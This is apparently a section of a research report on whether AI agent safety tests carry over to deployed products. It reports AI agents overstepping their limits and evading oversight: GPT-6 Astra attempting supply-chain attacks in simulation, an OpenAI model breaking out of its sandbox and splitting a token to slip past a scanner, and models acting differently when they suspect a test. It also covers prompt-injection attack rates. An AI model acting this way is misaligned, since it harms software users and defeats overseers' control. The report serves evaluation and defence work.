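AISI then tested for the same behavior in simulation. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 model-written scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Another model makes up the result of every tool call, so the agent never touches a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times, mostly at maximum reasoning effort, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

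The testers counted supply-chain attacks, which are attempts to put malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports them in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the agent was still working toward an attack, so a longer test would probably have found more.

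These rates are averages over scenarios that AISI designed to elicit the behavior, and the model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what was likely to elicit it. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra in early testing, the rate was 26 out of 50 runs, or 52%. That figure is the appropriate worst case from this study, but neither it nor the averages measure how often the behavior occurs in real sessions.

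The researchers added one sentence to the instructions for the ten most provocative scenarios: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An operator could therefore prevent most of these attacks with one such sentence, though an 8% rate after an explicit prohibition is still high.

The other detail is the scaffold's default reply. In 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action. Nobody was there to answer, so the scaffold sent its standard automated reply, which told the agent to proceed using its best judgment. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of the runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human operator might have refused, and a scaffold could send a refusal by default. The study didn't test either, so the 29.2% applies to agents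 that run unattended and receive a permissive reply.

The main objection to the results is that Astra often noticed signs of a simulation and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead with an attack. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks. They still find the behavior concerning because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and because the attacks broke its instructions whether or not the targets existed.

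Awareness of a test can also make a model misbehave less. To follow up on the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues resumed the task in simulation with seven models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Six often continued the attack, even though they said when asked directly that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, and the researchers suspect this was partly because it more often recognized a possible test of its alignment. A model may therefore behave worse in a test than in deployment if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct. The sizes of these errors are unknown, so nobody can simply correct for them.

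Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's record of earlier work suggesting that the target was a real person outside the exercise, but the model still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Because of results like these, they recommend treating misbehavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says the environment is simulated.

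AISI concludes that, in deployment, Astra may attempt actions that cause real harm, and may do so more often than earlier OpenAI models. It adds that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behavior it saw. It doesn't estimate how often customers will encounter this behavior.

### Two tests that rank the models differently

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks, or 0.06% and 0.13% of tasks, counting one flag per task.

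Both results can be right. Astra may be better behaved than Sol in everyday coding and worse in a hard hacking task where the permitted routes have failed. Which model is riskier overall then depends on how common such tasks are. Let s be the share of sessions that resemble AISI's scenarios, and suppose for the sake of argument that the two tests count equally bad events. Astra is the riskier model when

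s × (29.2% − 6.3%) > (1 − s) × (0.135% − 0.063%)

This holds when s is above about 0.3%, or one session in 320. Most companies that use a coding agent for ordinary software are probably well below that share, but a security firm could easily be above it. The exact threshold is unreliable because a flag in OpenAI's simulation is not equivalent to a completed attack in AISI's. The calculation still shows why a company can't choose between the two models using either test alone.

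The average can also hide a particular kind of misbehavior. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. A company that keeps passwords or keys where an agent can reach them might reasonably care more about those flags than about the total.

### Results with safeguards on and off

AISI ran both tests with the classifiers off, so readers can't tell from its reports how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have a similar gap. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on Astra without the safeguards that customers' sessions have. It deliberately chose difficult conversations for the harmful-request tests, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The same system card includes tests for users under 18 that were run with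 the protections for those users in place, so two of its tables can describe different configurations.

OpenAI also reports a worst-case score for jailbreaks, in which a model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This score measures the worst case over attempts within one configuration and doesn't cover other scaffolds or toolsets.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, include a matched comparison of computer use with and without the extra safeguards. VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts broke 78.6% of scenarios without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the safeguards may have protected only three. Such a small difference could be due to chance, but a company that relied on the safeguards alone would have been exposed to a persistent attacker.

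Auto-review's 69% reduction in the Trajectory Labs test of Codex is not directly comparable to the Opus 4.6 figures, though it looks more impressive. It is based on single attempts, whereas the Opus 4.6 figures count scenarios broken within 200 attempts. An attacker who can keep trying may still get past Auto-review.

OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all tool-using sessions in Astra's external deployment, and these comparisons don't include it. If the monitor works well, the rate of completed harm among customers could be far below the rates in the system card, even though the model is just as inclined to cause harm.

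## From laboratory tests to shipped products and third-party integrations

A test result can carry over to a product in three ways. The product may show the same kinds of failure as the test, it may keep the same ranking of models, or its agents may fail at a similar rate. A result can carry over in one of these ways but not another. Suppose two agents obey planted instructions in 10% and 5% of test scenarios, and in 0.02% and 0.01% of customers' sessions. The test ranked the agents correctly, which is enough for a buyer choosing between them, but both rates were 500 times too high for anyone estimating the risk in the product.

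Gaps that large are to be expected with indirect prompt injection, because a test supplies an attack every time and most real sessions contain none. If a is the share of sessions in which the agent reads an attack, then

harm per session = a × ASR

In the example, a is one session in 500. A red team can measure the ASR in a laboratory, but it can't measure a there, because a depends on how many attackers there are and where they leave their text. The ASR may also change, because the product differs from the tested system.

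### What changes between the test and the product

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. The table lists the main differences and the effect of each that existing evidence suggests.

| Change from test to product | Expected effect on harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different scaffold version | Either direction | Scaffold swaps have changed results by anything from almost nothing to tens of points |
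| Safeguards switched on | Lower | Auto-review cut successful injections against Codex by about 69% |
| Tools that users install | Higher for injection | A new tool can bring in untrusted text or make a harmful action possible |
| Real credentials and data | More damage per failure, unclear effect on the rate | Claude Code's auto mode missed fewer dangerous actions on systems labelled as production |
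| Longer sessions | Higher | OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs |
| Fewer signs of a test | Unclear | Suspecting a test seems to make some models behave better and others worse |

Products often have a person watching them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, found that most episodes of misaligned behavior did no damage to the system. It attributes this to developers correcting the agent before problems could spread, and warns against reading it as evidence that the agents are safe. Command-line sessions, in which developers delegate more work, involved more damage to projects and outside systems, but the interface may not be the cause, since developers may also choose the command line for riskier jobs. Unattended laboratory runs and products that run agents in the background both lack a developer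 watching to correct mistakes.

### Failures that earlier tests missed

OpenAI's account of long-horizon models describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox that blocked outside access, then published its result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

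A test with a 30-minute limit would not have recorded the escape. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in later records. This happened during an internal evaluation, so longer tests can find some failures that shorter ones miss.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled it while the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A test that judged each command separately might have passed every step.

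OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behavior in production, but gives no rates for either, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two were related.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action, a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, did nothing only because it timed out, so the severity rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that claim covers only this limited internal use, not tests such as the one that led to the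 attack on Hugging Face.

### Forecasts built from real conversations

OpenAI has also built tests directly from ordinary use. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method with four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
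2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Have a grader model check the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes an analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

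Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehavior are much more common than others, so any forecast that kept them in roughly the right order would correlate well. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts rates better than assuming they will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66).

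The simulation did better in categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11. Across several releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations that earlier models handled badly. But developers don't know before release which rates will change, so they can't tell when to trust the simulation over the previous model's rate.

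The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. A test built from real conversations gave a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than to changes in what users asked. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

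There are still few true advance forecasts. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they used a method that had been updated after the model's release. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that later changes to the method made it infeasible to check those forecasts fairly.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulations, one of Sol and one of GPT-5.5. If the simulation multiplies each model's true rate r by the same error b, the error cancels:

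(b × r of Sol) / (b × r of GPT-5.5) = (r of Sol) / (r of GPT-5.5)

The comparison can then be right even when both absolute rates are wrong. It fails when the error differs between the models, for example because only one heavily uses a tool that the simulation reproduces poorly.

The checked forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT use. They exclude Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other companies call OpenAI's models. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000.

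Williams and colleagues extended the method to agents, using about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI's employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model simulated the tool results. With only the basic setup, a GPT-5.4 judge that compared a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

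When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 with this setup, they got misbehavior rates similar to the real ones. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 had also produced the original runs, so the second model could often reuse recorded tool results. It can reuse fewer of them when a new model takes a different route. The paper also forecasts GPT-5.5's behavior as an agent, but has no observed rates to compare with the forecast.

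Outside evaluators generally can't see production conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody has shown that a similar public collection would work for agents.

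### Tests that models can recognize

Real conversations also contain fewer clues that a test is under way. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight during the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
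|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. The mathematics problems were almost always recognizable as tests, yet GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. The risk of mispredicting how the model will behave in deployment is greatest in the tests for scheming and cheating, where it often reasoned about oversight and this reasoning seemed to affect its decisions more often than in simulated deployment.

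The subject matter may account for some of the gap. A task with a forbidden shortcut is more likely to lead a model to reason about oversight than a request for a recipe, whether or not the task is a test. A fairer comparison would use real sessions in which a similar shortcut was available to the agent. The study also doesn't estimate how much recognition changed the rate of misbehavior, so testers can't use these figures to correct their results.

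It may also become harder to tell when a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's written reasoning reveals less about its intentions, reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't notice one.

### One model in two agent frameworks

Companies often run the same model in different frameworks, so a prediction also has to hold when the framework changes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The copies had the same tool interfaces as the originals, and programs checked the copies' final state to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

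Only GPT-5.2 ran in two frameworks, OpenClaw and the OpenAI Agents SDK (a kit for building agents). The table shows its attack success rate (ASR) per task in each framework. In the misuse tests, the user could also plant instructions elsewhere.

| Type of work | Injection, Agents SDK | Injection, OpenClaw | Misuse, Agents SDK | Misuse, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 types | 46.7% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 38.6% |
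| Office workflow | 63.1% | 26.1% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| File systems | 44.3% | 20.0% | 83.6% | 33.7% |
| Coding | 79.3% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Legal | 66.2% | 65.0% | 59.5% | 51.5% |
| Medical | 47.2% | 48.2% | 71.1% | 43.1% |
| Browser | 24.8% | 27.6% | 20.3% | 22.8% |

Overall, OpenClaw lowered the attack success rate by 11 percentage points for injection and 20 for misuse. It did not lower the rates for browser agents, but it cut them by more than half for file-system agents.

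Part of the drop on office tasks may be due to inability, since GPT-5.2's success on harmless office tasks also fell, from 76.4% to 61.0%. Inability is a poor explanation for the file-system result, because success on harmless tasks there barely changed (80.0% and 78.6%).

The attacks probably favored OpenClaw, because Chen and colleagues kept those that had already worked against a stand-in agent (they give GPT-5.1 in OpenAI Agents SDK as an example). Attacks tuned against OpenClaw might have narrowed the gap or reversed it. The results also show how quickly an attack success rate can go out of date. Every attack had worked against the stand-in, but fewer than half of the injections worked against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's own framework. Some of that drop would have occurred even if the model had not changed, because an attack that worked once won't always work again.

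Chen and colleagues conclude that scaffold design is the main factor in robustness for most of the agents they tested. Their comparison of one model in two frameworks is weak evidence for that, and their other comparisons often change the model as well as the scaffold. For example, they credit OpenClaw with stronger safeguards against outside plugins because attacks planted in tools succeeded 21.1% of the time there, compared with 63.4% in Google's framework. But the OpenClaw figure was measured with GPT-5.5, and the rate in OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro was 63.8%.

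The kinds of failure varied less than the rates. Agents tended to be most vulnerable to harms spread over several ordinary-looking steps, such as leaking data, and most resistant to requests for openly forbidden content. One failure, however, depended on the framework. Agents in OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's framework often carried out a harmful action and then refused. Chen and colleagues suspect this happens because those frameworks send tool calls in batches, whereas Claude Code and OpenClaw send them one at a time.

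### Agents that other companies build

In a third-party integration, one company supplies the model and another builds the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, using public information available by the end of 2025. Two of these products show how control can differ.

| Part of the agent | ChatGPT Agent | HubSpot Breeze Agents |
|---|---|---|
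| Model | OpenAI | OpenAI's models, which the platform selects automatically |
| Scaffold | OpenAI | HubSpot |
| Task instructions | The user, in chat | HubSpot's templates, which the customer fills in |
| Approval of actions | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | On by default, but the customer can change it |
| Public safety testing of the agent | An agent-specific system card | A penetration test with no published method or results |

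OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent cover the model and scaffold that users get. For a Breeze agent, OpenAI's tests cover the model, and HubSpot can test its templates and scaffold. Neither company knows in advance what a customer will write in the template or which events will trigger the agent. The customer knows both but can't inspect the model.

A model developer's results therefore carry over best when they depend on something that stays with the model. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers that monitor the model as it generates an answer, and these should also protect integrations that call Sol through OpenAI's servers. Those integrations won't have approval prompts like the ones in Codex unless the integrator builds them.

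Third-party products can also lack the instructions a model was tested with. OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts to stop them from overwriting users' data. An integrator who wrote her own prompt might have lost that protection without knowing it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when those prompts are absent, so its result on the overwriting test should carry over better. But trained behavior can still change in a new scaffold, as DrugAgent's effect on GPT-5.2 shows.

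For computer use, GPT-5.6 follows a policy on which actions need the user's confirmation. API customers can change parts of this policy, so OpenAI's test results apply to an integration only if its policy is similar to the one tested.

Developers publish their own safety test results for few agent products. Only four of the 30 products in the index had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers reported capability benchmark scores for nine of the 30.

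These counts measure disclosure, and a company may have run tests it didn't publish. Only four of the developers gave substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections, and some will have published more since the end of 2025. For most products in the index, a buyer still has little evidence about the agent itself.

Companies that deploy agents may also have little formal testing to share. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies used no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. These methods can reveal common problems in the real configuration, but they are poorly suited to finding an attack that no user has yet encountered.

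### Which results carry over

Of a red team's results, the finding that an agent can fail in a certain way is the most likely to hold in a product. It doesn't require an estimate of how often the circumstances arise, and similar failures appeared across the frameworks that Chen and colleagues tested. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because a longer session, a more persistent model or a new tool can produce a failure that had no chance to occur in the test. Failures can also go unnoticed when an agent finishes its task, as happened in HarnessAudit. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, agents created test or draft files that nobody had requested in up to 79% of runs, often while appearing to complete the work.

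Rankings of models carry over less reliably from tests to products. They should hold when the test and the product involve similar work and the test distorts every model's rate by about the same factor. They can fail when the work changes. For example, GPT-6 Astra looked worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's hacking scenarios but better in OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding.

Absolute rates carry over least well from laboratory tests to shipped products and third-party integrations. The good forecasts come from one company's chat traffic and concern misbehavior in ordinary conversations, with no outside attacker. No published study appears to have compared an agent's ASR in a red-team test with the share of real attacks that succeed against the same product. For third-party integrations, nobody seems to have checked a developer's propensity test results against how its customers' agents behaved.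 Anthropic's figures on harm by permission mode come from real sessions, but they have no matching laboratory test.

Even a company with full access to its logs would find the missing comparison difficult to make for prompt injection. It would have to count the attacks its agents ignored as well as the ones that worked, and an agent that ignores an instruction in a web page may leave no sign that the instruction was there.

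## Designing and reporting tests across configurations

Testing every combination of settings soon takes too many runs to be practical. Suppose a team wants to compare three scaffolds, three toolsets, three permission modes, two memory settings (empty and filled) and three levels of reasoning effort. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 162 configurations. The Trajectory Labs test of coding agents used 72 scenarios with ten repeats of each. At that size, each configuration takes 720 runs and the full plan takes 116,640.

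A much smaller plan starts from a baseline configuration and changes one setting at a time. The baseline and nine variations make ten cells, which take 7,200 runs. This plan misses any failure that occurs only when two settings change together.

### Testing a fraction of the combinations

A fractional design tests a chosen subset of the cells and changes several settings at once in a balanced pattern. The table compares the two approaches in an invented case with three settings. The attack works 20% of the time when the new scaffold has a web tool, and never otherwise.

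| Scaffold | Web tool | Effort | True ASR | One at a time | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | Low | 0% | Tested | |
| Old | Off | High | 0% | Tested | Tested |
| Old | On | Low | 0% | Tested | Tested |
| Old | On | High | 0% | | |
| New | Off | Low | 0% | Tested | Tested |
| New | Off | High | 0% | | |
| New | On | Low | 20% | | |
| New | On | High | 20% | | Tested |

Both plans test four of the eight cells. Changing one setting at a time gives 0% in all four, so the team would conclude that the attack doesn't work. With the half fraction, the team would find the attack but couldn't tell which settings made it work. The high-effort cells in that plan average 10% and the low-effort cells average 0%, so effort appears to matter even though it has no effect. Testing one more cell, the new scaffold with the web tool at low effort, would show that the attack doesn't need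 high effort.

For the five settings in the first example, a standard balanced plan has 18 cells. Running the 72 scenarios twice in each cell takes 2,592 runs. Each scaffold appears in six cells, which gives it 864 runs, compared with 720 in the plan that changes one setting at a time. The balanced plan gives each scaffold more runs because every run contributes to the estimates for all five settings. Interactions can still distort those estimates, as one did for effort above.

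A red team that mainly wants to find failures may prefer a plan that tests every pair of options together at least once. The five settings have 78 such pairs, and changing one setting at a time covers only 46 of them. The ten cells below cover all 78 with the same 7,200 runs.

| Cell | Scaffold | Toolset | Permission mode | Memory | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Manual | Filled | Low |
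| 2 | A | 2 | Auto | Filled | High |
| 3 | A | 3 | Bypass | Empty | Medium |
| 4 | B | 1 | Auto | Filled | Medium |
| 5 | B | 2 | Bypass | Filled | Low |
| 6 | B | 3 | Manual | Empty | High |
| 7 | C | 1 | Bypass | Empty | High |
| 8 | C | 2 | Manual | Empty | Medium |
| 9 | C | 3 | Auto | Empty | Low |
| 10 | C | 3 | Bypass | Filled | High |

If an attack works only in cell 6, the team can change that cell's settings one by one to find which ones matter. The plan can still miss a failure that needs three particular options together. It also requires every scaffold to offer the same permission modes, but real products don't. Codex's Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode send different actions to the reviewer, so switching between them changes more than the scaffold.

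### Which settings to cross in full

Two settings are worth testing in every combination when one gives the agent a way to cause harm and the other controls it. Toolset and permission mode are a good example, since a new tool may allow an action that requires review in one mode but not in another. Testing three toolsets in three modes takes nine cells. Varying the scaffold, memory and effort one at a time adds five more, for a total of 14 cells and 10,080 runs.

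Earlier results suggest two other pairs of factors to test together. The first is model and scaffold, which interact strongly enough to reverse some rankings. The second is thinking and type of agent, because thinking made Claude Opus 4.8 harder to attack as a coding agent but easier to attack in a browser. A team that sells one product with a fixed scaffold can skip the first pair and use its runs to test the second.

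Interactions also take more runs to measure than single effects. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate has twice the variance of a simple comparison with the same number of runs per configuration. It also requires four configurations instead of two. Detecting a 5-point interaction therefore takes roughly four times as many total runs as detecting a 5-point difference between two configurations.

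### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the team wants to tell an ASR of 5% from one of 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If every run is independent, the standard approximation is

runs per arm ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where an arm is one of the two configurations and p₁ and p₂ are their rates. This gives about 431 runs per arm, and a slightly more exact version gives 435.

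As in the Trajectory Labs test, repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario and k is the number of repeats, the team has to multiply the number of runs it would need if they were independent by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, and the comparison takes about 2,400 runs per arm, or 240 scenarios. A test with 72 scenarios and ten repeats provides only as much information as about 131 independent runs per arm, enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of about 15%.

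Running each scenario more times reduces the number of scenarios the team needs but increases the total number of runs. With one run per scenario, the team needs 435 scenarios and 435 runs per arm. With two, it needs 327 scenarios and 654 runs per arm. More repeats can't reduce the number of scenarios below about 218. A team may reasonably choose more repeats if writing scenarios costs it more than computing.

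The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but a small pilot can provide an estimate to use instead. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes statistical models that separate the difficulty of test items from other variation. NIST applied these models to results from 22 language models.

Using the same scenarios in both arms can reduce the cost considerably, because a scenario that is easy to attack raises both rates and mostly cancels out of the difference. Let r be the correlation between a scenario's true success rates in the two arms. Then

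scenarios ≈ 435 × [ρ(1 − r) + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ten repeats and ρ still at 0.5, sharing scenarios between arms reduces the number needed from 240 to about 131 when r is 0.5, and to about 65 (650 runs per arm) when r is 0.8. The analysis has to compare the arms scenario by scenario to achieve this reduction. The reduction is smaller when the new configuration changes which attacks work, because r is then low.

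Testing many settings also produces false alarms. Nine independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time. The safest check is to repeat a surprising result on fresh scenarios. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, similarly recommends adjusting a test on one set of items and reporting results on another. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final results. At 25%, a red team that needs 240 scenarios for its final comparison would have to write 960 in total. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so it makes sense to decide the size of the final set first.

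### Three institutes and one math test

Even a simple test can give different results when two teams think they are running it the same way. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in late 2024. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

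Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write. Correcting these problems raised Singapore's figure to 96.2%. Its measured error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes in Singapore's test had come from the test setup.

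A second test, of reading comprehension, gave scores of 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The teams had deliberately used different prompts. The US team had spent more time improving its prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others gave basic instructions. There was no error to correct, so the scores can be interpreted only alongside the prompts.

Neither test involved tools, memory or an attacker. A red team has more settings to report, and an unnoticed difference in them can matter more because the rates are often only a few percent.

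### What another team needs to repeat a test

The table lists what a report on an agent red team should contain and compares it with current guidance.

| Part of the test | What to record | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The question, the type of harm and the product or use it concerns | NIST and NAAIMES both ask for objectives |
| Model | Exact version, provider, test dates and known serving details | NAAIMES asks for version, provider and serving details |
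| Sampling | Temperature, top_p, top_k, reasoning effort and token limits | NAAIMES asks for inference settings |
| Scaffold | Version, context handling, retries, stopping rules and automatic replies | NAAIMES asks for the version of the test code but leaves scaffold design to other documents |
| Tools and environment | Tool definitions, installed programs, network access and credentials | NAAIMES leaves sandbox settings to other documents |
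| Instructions and memory | Full system prompt, project files, starting memory and when testers clear it | NAAIMES asks for prompt templates, and Singapore's institute adds memory |
| Permissions and safeguards | Mode, rules, reviewer model, active filters and who answers prompts | NAAIMES asks whether safeguards were on and why |
| Attacker | Goals, methods, number of attempts and the system used to develop the attacks | NAAIMES asks for the methods and effects of any jailbreaking attempts, though red teaming is outside its scope |
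| Scoring | What counts as one attack, the grader's version and human checks | NAAIMES asks for scoring settings and human checks |
| Results | Successes and attempts per scenario, uncertainty, harmless-task success and logs | NAAIMES asks for uncertainty and full logs |

NIST's main guidance on automated evaluations is AI 800-2, released as a draft in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems. It describes practices for setting objectives, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) gives one example from the draft, a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent.

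The NAAIMES guidance, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft. It explicitly excludes red teaming, agent evaluations and tests of propensity. Its advice on versions, settings and logs still applies to an agent red team, and NAAIMES asks evaluators to document the methods and effects of any jailbreaking attempts. But a team that followed only this guidance could leave the permission mode and the agent's starting memory out of its report.

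The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) asks testers to reproduce the product's tools, memory, filters and outside connections. It also says evaluators still need shared reporting standards to compare results from different systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

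Reports also need results for each scenario, since agents with the same average can differ in how consistently they fail. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft suggests considering item-level results and treats the number of runs per task mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want to make several runs per task a basic requirement, and used five in their own study.

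However, a complete public report could help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default but advises against publishing working jailbreak methods. Testers can send those methods to the developer or a government institute and give the public a general description. Most of the configuration should be safe to publish, so withholding the attacks is a poor reason to leave out the scaffold version or permission mode. ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, such as payment from the company whose product they tested.

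### When to test again

Few teams can repeat a whole test after every update. The table lists a suggested partial rerun for each common change, based mainly on the effects that earlier studies measured.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version or default effort level | All types of attack in the main configurations |
| Scaffold update that affects prompts, context, tool calls or stopping | Long tasks, adaptive attacks and harmless tasks |
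| New tool or outside connection | Injection and misuse scenarios that use it, in every available permission mode |
| New permission default, rule or reviewer model | Dangerous and harmless actions that the change affects |
| New wording about authority or autonomy in the system prompt | Misuse and propensity scenarios |
| New rule for saving or retrieving memory | Attacks that span several sessions |
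| New attack method or a real incident | That attack and close variants in every exposed configuration |

Some updates need no new runs. If more customers switch to a permission mode that the team has already tested, the team can recalculate the average using the new share of customers in each mode.

Other changes may happen without announcement. NAAIMES warns that a provider can alter a model's behavior by changing how it serves the model, in ways that are hard to see in overall scores. Running a small fixed test on a regular schedule can help detect these changes, but attack success is a weak signal when it is rare. In 100 runs, a rise from 1% to 2% means one extra success on average. Harmless-task success, refusals and token use may reveal a change sooner because every run provides information about them.

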